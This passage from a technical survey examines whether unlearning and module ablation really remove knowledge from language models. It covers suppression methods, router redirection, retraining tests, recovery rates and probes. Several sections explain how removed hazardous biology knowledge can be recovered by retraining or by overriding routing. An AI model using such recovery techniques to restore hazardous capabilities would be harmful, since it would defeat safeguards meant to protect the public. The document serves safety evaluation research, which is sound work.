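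At moderate settings, the core learns to work without the modules, but only on general text. GRAM always trains on labeled virology with the virology module on, and SGTM likewise processes every labeled biology article with the whole network. The later layers first process forget text without the module during the test. A good core ratio after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablation caused no such damage on the forget set.

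#### What to put in the module's place

Both methods use zero ablation, which replaces the deleted part's output with zero. Mean ablation instead uses that part's average output over a body of text, as in the last column of the table above. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a different input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters and no reserved modules.

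They used 46 tasks from four domains. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of the MLP units mattered most, ablated those units, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain:

| Domain | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
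|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.5 | 6.2 | 19.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 6.2 | 8.0 | 32.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 3.7 | 1.8 | 14.9 |
| Social reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

Ablating the same units, which held the same knowledge, lowered the model's physical reasoning score by 1.8 points with one method and 14.9 with another. Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to have the largest effect because it gives the network evidence for the wrong answer. They warn that zero and mean ablation can both push the network's activations outside their range in training, which makes it hard to distinguish a unit's importance from the disruption caused by the ablation itself. With all three methods, scores fell much less on tasks from other domains, so the direction of an ablation's effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

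For a module, comparing zero ablation with mean ablation would be a useful check. If the forget loss rose by 0.3 nats when the module's output was set to zero, but by only 0.1 nats when it was set to its average over general text, most of the 0.3-nat increase would come from removing that constant average.

#### Dependence and storage

A drop in performance after ablation shows that a skill depends on the ablated part, but not necessarily that the part contained the skill. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that particular skills depend on. They switched off random subsets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the drop. In models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, setting the output of as few as five heads to zero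 cut performance on the target skill by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected.

In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues also kept the attention heads for a skill and switched off most of the others, and the model did poorly at the skill. They conclude that the heads are necessary but not sufficient, and that other essential processing happens elsewhere in the network. Deleting the five heads for arithmetic would cause a large, selective drop in arithmetic performance but leave most of the machinery for arithmetic in the model.

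#### Self-repair

Ablating a module can also change the output by less than the module contributed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, another compensates. It also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score (logit) of the most likely token, and may lower it less if an ablation has already reduced it. Suppose a module adds 3 to the logit of "capsid" and a late block takes 1 away. If the block takes away only 0.2 once the module is off, the logit falls by 2.2 instead of 3. These effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and would be an obvious reason for a network to have backups.

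In self-repair, later layers compensate for some of what an ablated module contributed, so comparing the loss before and after ablation understates that contribution. This matters less when comparing the ablated model with a filtered model, because the loss after ablation already includes the effect of that compensation.

### Methods that suppress

A module can end up suppressing knowledge by accident. Many unlearning methods have objectives that suppression satisfies in full.

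MaxEnt works on the output. The entropy of a model's prediction is

$$H = -\sum_{w} p_w \ln p_w$$

and it is highest, at $\ln V$, when every token has the same probability. Roland and colleagues ran MaxEnt for 2,000 steps on the full-data baseline, raising the entropy on forget text while keeping the ordinary loss on retain text low. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the retain loss had a weight of between 50 and 600 relative to the entropy.

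This objective doesn't measure what the weights contain, so any change that flattens the predictions on virology text satisfies it. The easiest change may be a small one that detects virology and flattens the output in response, which would require the model to still recognize the subject.

MaxEnt may change the model only a little. In the fireworks example, the MaxEnt model with all four topics removed begins its continuation with the same 15 words as the baseline, though the words were drawn at random from each model's probabilities. The draws presumably used the same random numbers, and the probabilities must have been nearly the same too. This is one sample, and none of the 15 words is specifically about a deadline, so it shows only that the rest of the baseline is still there.

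RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward a random direction on text about the subject to be forgotten, and keeps them near their original values on other text. The later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the subject comes up, so the loss rises.

Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to their Wikipedia baseline as a comparison for SGTM. RMU changed only the MLP weights in three of the 16 layers, over 250 steps of four passages each. Those weights are about a tenth of the model's 254 million. The rest stayed exactly as they were after training on all of Wikipedia's biology. Some of the biology may have been in the three altered layers, but RMU would count as successful even if none of it was. A little retraining largely reverses both MaxEnt and RMU.

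#### Redirecting the router

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to suppress knowledge. Each layer has many experts, as in DEMix, but a small trained router chooses among them for every token. The router multiplies the token's representation $x$ by a table of weights $\Theta$ to get one score per expert, and only the experts with the highest scores run. An unlearning method can reduce performance on virology either by erasing what the experts learned or by changing the router so that virology questions go to experts that learned little about virology.

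Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, argue that training favors the router. One small table controls every expert in a layer, so a small change there has a large effect, and the unlearning gradients they measured were larger for the router than for the experts. To see how far the choice of experts moved, they compared the set $S$ that each input used before unlearning with the set $S'$ it used afterward:

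$$\text{routing stability} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

If a layer uses four experts per token and two of them change, the stability is 2/6, or 0.33. In models with 14 and 30 billion parameters, ordinary unlearning methods lowered average stability to between 0.21 and 0.45. These averages come from retain text, so the redirection also disrupted how the model handled subjects it was supposed to keep.

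Their remedy restricts how unlearning can change the router. An update must not change an expert's score on retain text that already used that expert, and it must not raise the score on other retain text enough for the expert to be chosen. This kept stability at 0.94 or higher and shifted more of the unlearning into the experts.

Zhu and colleagues checked whether the knowledge had survived in the bypassed experts by sending the forget questions back to the experts that had originally handled them. The recovery rate was 11% after ordinary unlearning and 3% with the restriction. An attacker needs the weights to override the router this way, so the knowledge may be effectively inaccessible to a user who can only type questions.

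### Gone for whom?

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) makes this dependence on the reader precise. Under the ordinary definition of information, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because the plans determine its contents, even though it is useless to someone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, which stands for everything a given reader can compute.

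Let $X$ be what the reader sees and $Y$ what the reader wants to predict. The predictive entropy is the lowest average loss that any predictor $f$ in the set achieves, either with $X$ or with an empty input $\varnothing$:

$$H_{\text{with}} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[X](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\text{without}} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

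The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that $X$ makes possible:

$$\text{usable information} = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the next word is "capsid" half the time and "teapot" the other half, and the shuffled model always gives the wrong word a probability of 0.9. A reader who ignores the model and gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. A reader who uses the model's probabilities as they stand has a loss of 2.30 nats. Someone who can do only these two things does best by ignoring the model, so the usable information is zero. A reader who can also swap the two probabilities has a loss of 0.11 nats, so for that reader the same model has 0.59 nats of usable information.

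Swapping the words back creates no information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can make existing information easier to use without violating the mathematical rule that processing never adds any. Decrypting a message does the same, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) observes that a network's internal activations may contain a lot of information about something in such a tangled form that a simple reader can extract little of it.

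Saying that knowledge has been removed then means that a particular reader can predict the subject no better with the ablated model than with the filtered model. The claim has to specify what the reader can see (outputs, activations or weights) and what resources the reader has, such as computing power and text on the subject.

Asking whether knowledge is still in the model is useful only if we specify the reader, meaning whoever is trying to extract it. Per-topic loss assumes a reader who takes the output probabilities at face value, and a constant bias is enough to hide the knowledge from that reader. Nearly every removal method fails against a reader with unlimited resources, because any influence of the virology papers on the remaining weights counts as information. Even if GRAM never let virology text update the core, the core would still train on some general text with the virology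 module on, so its exact weights would depend slightly on what the module had learned.

Switching off a module is enough protection against people who can only send questions to the developer's servers. But if someone steals the complete model file, or the developer publishes it, anyone who has the file can switch the module back on. Roland and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who release a model's weights ablate the dangerous modules first.

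### Evidence from how the model was trained

Developers of modular models can avoid much of this problem because they know which text changed which weights. If virology papers updated only the module, and the developer has deleted it, the remaining weights were never trained directly on those papers. This argument doesn't rely on the loss, so shuffled words and depressed logits don't affect it. It doesn't apply to MaxEnt and RMU, because they start from a model whose weights have all been trained on the subject.

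The argument is strongest for LoRA adapters on a filtered base, because the base was fully trained before any labeled virology was used. It is nearly as strong for SGTM in its default form, where labeled biology changes only the reserved weights. Unlabeled biology still updates the whole network, but a filtered model would also train on those articles, so they do not count against removal in the relative sense.

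When Roland and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model with GRAM, they set $p_{\text{as}}$ to 0.5, so half of the virology batches also updated the core. They sampled virology text at three times its share of the data. As a result, the core received updates from about 60 million tokens of virology text, counting repeats, which is 1.5 times the size of the virology set. The separation therefore depends on the module absorbing most of the material.

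The module was also on during all of those updates. The core could have learned virology in a form that works only with the module's output, like the late unit that needed the module's constant 3. Switching the module off would then raise the loss on virology to about the filtered model's level, even though what the core had learned would still be in the core.

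## Does the loss stay high when the model is trained on the subject again?

If GRAM's core learned some virology in a form that works only with the module on, a little further training on virology should restore that knowledge, because most of what the model needs is already in its weights. A filtered model has to learn the same material from scratch, which should take longer. In the retraining test, researchers therefore train the ablated model and a filtered model on the same sample of text about the removed subject and compare their losses on held-out text as training proceeds.

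Stored knowledge should return faster than a model could learn it for the first time, as the example of the lowered logit shows. If an ablation lowered the score of "capsid" by 5 in every context, training only has to raise one number to restore the word. A model that never learned the word needs many examples to work out which contexts call for it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place.

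The test needs the filtered model because any language model gets better at virology when it trains on virology papers. Suppose that two models both start with a virology loss of 2.30 nats, and that the full-data baseline's loss is 2.00:

| Steps of retraining | Ablated model with hidden knowledge | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.01 |

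The two models' losses are equal before retraining and almost equal after 1,000 steps, because by then the filtered model has learned virology too. Only the losses in between show that the ablated model learned it faster.

### Nearly identical outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether models with almost the same outputs can relearn at different speeds. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a filtered model that saw only the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on text in both languages, by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

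$$D = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

Here $p_w$ is the oracle's probability for token $w$ and $q_w$ is the copy's. $D$ is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability, and their losses are then equal whatever the next token is. $D$ fell to nearly zero during the copying, so the bilingual model had become about as bad at Korean as a model never trained on any.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy in the same way, but from random weights. They then trained both copies and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, or 0.8% of the Korean text in the bilingual model's original training. They repeated the retraining with ten learning rates and judged each model at each point by the rate that worked best.

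The copy previously trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, while the copy that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same happened with arithmetic, in models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Both copies would have counted as successful removals under per-topic loss. Neither matched the oracle exactly, but both had been trained toward the same outputs, so the difference between them is most likely because one started from weights that contained Korean.

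A very high loss is no better as a sign of removal. Lee and colleagues also tried several unlearning methods on the bilingual model. Gradient difference, which trains the model to do as badly as possible on the forget text and well on the retain text, raised the Korean loss from 3.5 to 35.1 nats, far worse than blind guessing. MaxEnt raised it to 12.4 nats. The English loss rose by less than 0.15 nats in both cases, so the three-set test would have shown a large and selective effect. Yet both models relearned Korean quickly. The researchers also trained a new network from random weights to copy an unlearned model. The new network was also bad at Korean, but it relearned the language much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

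### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues ran the retraining test on all the methods they compared. On children's stories, they trained each ablated or unlearned model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each forgotten topic, or about 33,000 tokens per topic. They then recalculated the forget ratio:

| Method | Before | After | Gain | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.090 | 1.12 |
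| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.089 | 1.12 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.082 | 1.12 |
| Separate fully finetuned copies | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.084 | 1.12 |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 0.143 | 1.17 |
| DEMix | 0.257 | 0.302 | 0.045 | 1.18 |

The filtered models gain 0.090, which shows how much a model learns from the retraining itself. GRAM gains the same amount, so there is no sign of hidden knowledge in its core. MaxEnt gains about 60% more.

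The last column adjusts for the methods' different starting points. Because loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training, equal values in this column mean that the loss fell by about the same percentage. The value is 1.12 for all four methods that keep subject text wholly or largely out of the shared weights. After retraining, the adapters still have a lower ratio than filtering, but they also started lower.

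DEMix's margins of error, 0.03 before retraining and 0.04 after, are too wide to conclude much from its 1.18. MaxEnt's are wider still, at 0.06 and 0.05, so the size of its gain is uncertain, but its final position is clearer. The intervals for MaxEnt and filtering overlapped slightly before retraining but were well apart afterward, when MaxEnt was almost level with a baseline that never underwent unlearning.

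However, that baseline was not trained for the extra 75 steps. If it had been, its ratio would probably have risen above 1, so MaxEnt's 0.98 may not be a complete recovery. The baseline after the same retraining would be a fairer upper reference, just as the filtered model after retraining is the fair lower one.

#### Incomplete removal and suppression

The experiments with $p_{\text{as}}$, the probability that subject text also updates the core, help distinguish incomplete removal from suppression. Retraining raised GRAM's forget ratio from 0.69 to 0.78 at $p_{\text{as}} = 0$ and from 0.89 to 0.97 at $p_{\text{as}} = 1$. The gains are almost equal, although the core had learned much more about the forgotten topics at $p_{\text{as}} = 1$, because its loss already reflected that knowledge before retraining. MaxEnt started between these two, at 0.84, and gained considerably more than either.

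The previous section suggested that a core may come to depend on its modules, so that switching them off disrupts the later layers. Retraining should repair such damage quickly. Retraining raised the forget ratio by 0.12 (from 0.71 to 0.83) when a module was on in every batch of general text ($p_{\text{cr}} = 1$), and by 0.09 at the main setting of 0.5. The larger gain at 1 fits this explanation, but the gain of 0.13 at $p_{\text{cr}} = 0$ does not, because the core's general performance there did not depend on modules at all. These differences are not much larger than the margins of error, so they don't settle the question.

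The gap between kept and forgotten topics also remained after retraining when there were more modules, though it was fairly small at 20 topics. As the number of removable topics increased from 4 to 20, the forget ratio after retraining rose from about 0.71 to 0.84, while the retain ratio stayed around 0.9.

### Virology and model size

Roland and colleagues retrained the 800-million-parameter models on 512 sequences from each forgotten subject, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of that subject's training set. They trained each model until its loss on held-out text stopped improving, and reported the lowest loss it reached.

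MaxEnt had a low forget ratio before this retraining and a high one after it. GRAM and the LoRA adapters resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. If GRAM's core had stored much virology in a dormant form that needed the module, half a million tokens of further training should have brought back more than they taught the filtered model. The similar results suggest that it had not, but a small amount of dormant knowledge could go undetected because results vary between runs.

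The researchers also repeated the test on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always with 512 sequences. Retraining raised the forget ratio a lot in small models but changed it less in larger ones, for GRAM and the adapters as well as for filtering.

Roland and colleagues say they expected this, because the retraining sample shrank relative to the training data, from about 22% of each subject's training set at the smallest size to about 0.2% at the largest. The result is still relevant to someone who can obtain only a fixed number of papers, but it doesn't show that larger models would resist retraining better if the sample grew with them.

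### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues measured how many steps of retraining a model needed to reach a target loss, rather than its loss after a fixed amount of retraining. They retrained their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each model matched the full-data baseline's biology loss. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
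|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, ablated | 350 | 92 million |

The baseline's training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model and SGTM needed about two-thirds of that amount, while RMU needed about a tenth. The first two seem to have learned the subject almost from the beginning.

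The gap between RMU and the other models is large enough to be convincing, but the gap between 325 and 350 steps is too small. All four counts are multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers measured the loss every 25 steps. If so, two models that differed by a single step could appear to differ by 25.

Measuring only when the loss reaches the target also leaves out the rest of the curve. SGTM and the strict filter tied on that measure, but SGTM had the higher biology loss for the first 150 steps, so a higher target loss would have put it ahead.

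#### Matching general ability

SGTM might have relearned biology slowly because it was a somewhat weaker model overall. Shilov and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with the earlier filtered checkpoints that matched SGTM's general-knowledge loss. SGTM took about as many steps to reach the target as the weakly filtered checkpoint, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strictly filtered checkpoint's for roughly the first 100 steps. So general weakness doesn't seem to explain why SGTM relearned biology slowly.

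In this comparison, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered checkpoint's at first, and then the two losses followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues think SGTM may have erased some of the biology knowledge only superficially, so retraining recovered it easily, while most of the rest was gone.

SGTM's biology loss may also have fallen quickly because it started higher, since loss falls faster when it is high. If SGTM was further back on the same learning curve as the filtered model, its loss would drop steeply at first and then stay a few steps behind, a lag that would be hard to see after 300 steps. Researchers could separate the two explanations by counting SGTM's steps only from the point where its biology loss reached the filtered checkpoint's starting level. If SGTM still improved faster than the filtered model from there, that would favor superficial erasure.

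Some of the early drop in loss could also come from correcting the disturbance that an ablation causes. A few steps of training on any text might do this without teaching or recovering any biology. Retraining on general text alone would show how much the loss on biology falls for this reason. Cloud and colleagues included such a step in their virology test.

### Training also teaches

Testing on held-out text prevents the retrained model from scoring well by memorizing the test passages, but the model can still score well by learning facts that appear in both the retraining text and the held-out text. If a paper in the retraining sample explains what a capsid is, the model's loss will drop on every held-out paper that uses the word. The filtered model learns the same facts, so comparing the two models should cancel most of this effect. But developers of large models often have no filtered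 model.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) pointed out that relearning time means little without a reference for comparison. If a model recovers a skill in 300 steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether it had kept the skill or learned it again. They proposed a test that avoids this problem by using facts that are unrelated to each other.

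Their definition of removal is also stricter than matching a filtered model on average. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the organization had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

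Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose a set of facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on most of the facts.
4. Test it on the rest.

The retraining data doesn't include the test facts, so the model can't learn them from it. If the model still answers correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights. Retraining can reveal them because many unlearning methods seem to give the model a general tendency to withhold the whole set of facts, and training on some of the facts reverses that tendency for all of them.

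#### Recovery rates

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that shared information. Each set had 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format would not count as forgetting. They measured

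$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

on the test questions. The original model gets the same retraining here, which makes it a fairer upper reference than the baseline in the GRAM test.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. These results come from settings that lowered accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery much better. On the historical events, the facts were still recoverable after RMU at a setting that cut accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%.

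A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60%, an unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% scores 52.8%. That is about 79% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge still came back.

The results were different for made-up birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in a short extra round of training. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. In a control, a model that had never trained on the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the facts were independent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, complete removal would give a recovery rate just above 30%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training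 is more superficial and therefore easier to erase, and they warn that tests on such knowledge can make unlearning look better than it is.

Later experiments with other models and measures support the main result. RMU relearned fastest on Wikipedia, MaxEnt recovered the most on children's stories, and both recovered quickly on Korean. These experiments test models on ordinary held-out text or questions from the removed subject, so they rely on comparison with a filtered model rather than on independent facts.

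#### Independent facts for modules

The test needs facts that don't depend on each other, which rules out most skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of writing code, which includes writing Lisp. Knowing half of Lisp helps a programmer work out the other half, and the same is true of Spanish and multiplication.

Virology is more suitable because it includes many arbitrary names and numbers. Researchers who train a model from scratch could also invent catalogue numbers for a few thousand virus samples and add them to the virology papers before training. After ablating the module, they would retrain the model on half of the numbers and measure its loss on the other half. If the weights had kept none of the numbers, the model could do no better than chance on that second half. This test wouldn't need a filtered model for comparison, but it would only cover arbitrary facts, not an understanding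 of viruses.

### How much retraining is enough?

Every retrained model improves eventually, so the result depends on how much retraining the researchers allow. In these experiments, the amount ranges from 33,000 tokens per topic for children's stories to 92 million tokens of biology for Wikipedia.

Lee and colleagues compared unlearning methods after 40 and after 500 steps of retraining. Some of these methods were designed to resist relearning, either by making the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights or by adding noise to its internal activity on forget text. Their results still became significantly worse with stronger retraining, so stopping the test early would have overstated how well they resist relearning.

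The longest test used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained words from a list related to dangerous biology. The models still substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long, and earlier work had typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

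This doesn't contradict the Wikipedia results, where a strictly filtered model caught up with its baseline after 92 million tokens, because the two studies used different tasks. The Wikipedia models had to match the loss of a small baseline that had seen only 137 million tokens of biology, and much of that loss depends on ordinary scientific prose. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on expert-written questions from WMDP, and their baseline had learned from far more text. How long a filtered model takes to catch up therefore depends on the baseline, the measure and the retraining text, so a figure from one study can't be used as a standard for another.

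Accuracy on such questions also covers a narrow range. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline only until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

#### Learning rates

A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model in the time allowed, and one that is too high damages it. Either can make hidden knowledge look removed. The best rate may also differ between an ablated model and a filtered one, so using the same rate for both does not guarantee a fair comparison.

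Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and Deeb and Roger tried six, but Roland and colleagues used only one in their 800-million-parameter test. This probably matters little for the comparison between GRAM and the filtered models, since they are similar in design, though testing more rates might have revealed a difference.

Deeb and Roger tested representation noising, a method meant to make a model hard to retrain. They tried many learning rates and training lengths on a model that its developers had provided, and some combinations recovered as much accuracy as retraining the original model did. Slow relearning under one set of conditions can therefore mean that the method interferes with training under those conditions, rather than that the knowledge is gone.

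A smaller problem is that a wide search tends to inflate the reported accuracy. Deeb and Roger reported the best accuracy over six learning rates and six passes through the data, chosen on the test questions themselves. With two test sets of 157 questions each, chance can shift the accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the best of 36 results will tend to be a lucky one. This may be why the control model reached 31.2% on birthdays it had never seen. Choosing the best result raises the scores of both the original and unlearned models, so it should affect the recovery rate less than the raw scores.

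#### Stopping rules

Retraining on a small sample eventually raises the loss on held-out text, because the model memorizes the sample. A test after a fixed number of steps may therefore come before or after the model reaches its lowest loss. Roland and colleagues avoided this problem at 800 million parameters by reporting the lowest held-out loss. But that measure leaves out how quickly the model reached it, which should distinguish stored knowledge from new learning. If a suppressed model reached its lowest loss after 5 steps and a filtered model reached the same loss after 500, the two would get the same score.

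Publishing the whole curve of loss against retraining steps would avoid having to choose one step budget. If that takes too much space, the loss at several budgets would give most of the same information, and readers could see whether a method that leads at 10 steps still leads at 1,000.

#### What a failed recovery shows

Fast relearning is good evidence that a model kept something, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that it kept nothing. Deeb and Roger define the best unlearning method as the one that leaves the least to recover for the best possible attack, meaning the most effective way of using the weights and the retraining facts. Researchers can only try a few procedures. Whatever those procedures recover is a lower limit on what the weights contain:

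$$\text{recovered in the test} \;\leq\; \text{recoverable by the best procedure}$$

Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss stored knowledge. For example, if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not reveal the others.

Researchers looked for this weakness by building a model known to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, aiming to remove some people's birthdays and keep other people's. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

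In the tests of modules, models treated with MaxEnt and RMU recovered quickly under the same retraining budgets that left GRAM and SGTM models close to models trained on filtered data. Those budgets were therefore large enough to expose at least the kind of suppression that MaxEnt and RMU produce. Knowledge left in a core that had learned to rely on a module might be hidden differently. To find out whether retraining would expose it, researchers could train a core to depend on its module for a set of known facts, switch the module off, and measure how quickly the facts return.

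## What do tests other than loss reveal?

Retraining changes the weights that researchers want to examine, and it requires text on the removed subject. Other tests avoid at least one of these drawbacks. Researchers can ask the model questions, read its internal activations, round off its weights, or put the missing facts in its prompt. Each test measures something different, so the knowledge may seem absent in one test and present in another.

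### Question benchmarks

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, measures whether a model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. A high score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge and can use it, but a low score shows only that the model fails at this kind of question.

SGTM's models were too small for WMDP to show a loss of knowledge. Even on 1,000 four-option questions, guessing can easily give any score from 22% to 28%. Shilov and colleagues used loss instead, but warn that it may not show that a dangerous ability is gone. Roland and colleagues say loss strongly predicts performance on tasks but may not be a complete measure.

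Loss predicts an average over many tasks better than it predicts any one of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results on 46 tasks to see whether scores followed a simple function of the loss, such as

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Here $y$ is the score, $L$ is the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants for the task. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse as the loss fell.

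*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single task also varies a lot between checkpoints, especially in small models. Averaging over tasks cancels out some of this variation. The loss is itself an average over many kinds of text, so it probably reflects the general skill that most tasks share more than any specialized skill.

Accuracy also changes only when the model's first choice changes. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises each of the three wrong answers to 0.2. The loss on the right answer rises by 0.81 nats, but the model still answers correctly. On another question, the right answer falls from 0.33 to 0.30 while a wrong one rises from 0.30 to 0.32. The model now gets this question wrong, although the loss rises by only 0.10 nats.

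A trend is even harder to see when the models have similar losses. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in a group of models with a narrow range of losses, but they did find one in a group with a wider range. An ablated model and its baseline may differ in loss by only a few tenths of a nat.

The choice of test text can reverse a comparison between models. When researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on another collection called RedPajama seemed better at CoQA, a set of conversational questions, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the order was reversed. Similarly, loss on research papers might put two models in the wrong order for practical questions about laboratory work.

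*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or design, if they trained on the same data. A filtered model and a full-data baseline don't meet that condition, and an ablated model doesn't really meet it either, since ablation is meant to undo its training on one subject. The ablated model may match a half-trained baseline's virology loss because its English is better, yet answer fewer questions about viruses.

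### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model's weights. If the probe can predict a fact from the activations, the activations contain that fact in a form that a simple classifier can use.

A good probe score can be misleading. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe tests what the activations represent, whether or not the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned the answers from its own training examples.

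A researcher might train a probe to tell DNA viruses from RNA viruses, using the activations a model produces for each virus's name. The probe could memorize the names it trains on, so the researcher would test it on different names. The probe could still do well by learning that every name ending in "herpesvirus" belongs to a DNA virus, because the activations reflect the spelling of a name even if the model contains no knowledge about viruses.

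#### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random answers. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

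| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large MLP could have done so mostly by memorizing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is this low, researchers can't tell whether a probe has used the property they are studying or something else.

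Current studies often use linear probes for this reason. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also keeps all activations from the same chain of reasoning in either the training set or the test set, because they are very similar. A virology probe would need the same precaution for sentences from the same paper.

#### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does in the end. Imagine a sender who knows the correct labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first few labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until the receiver has every label. The total length in bits is

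$$L_{\text{code}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

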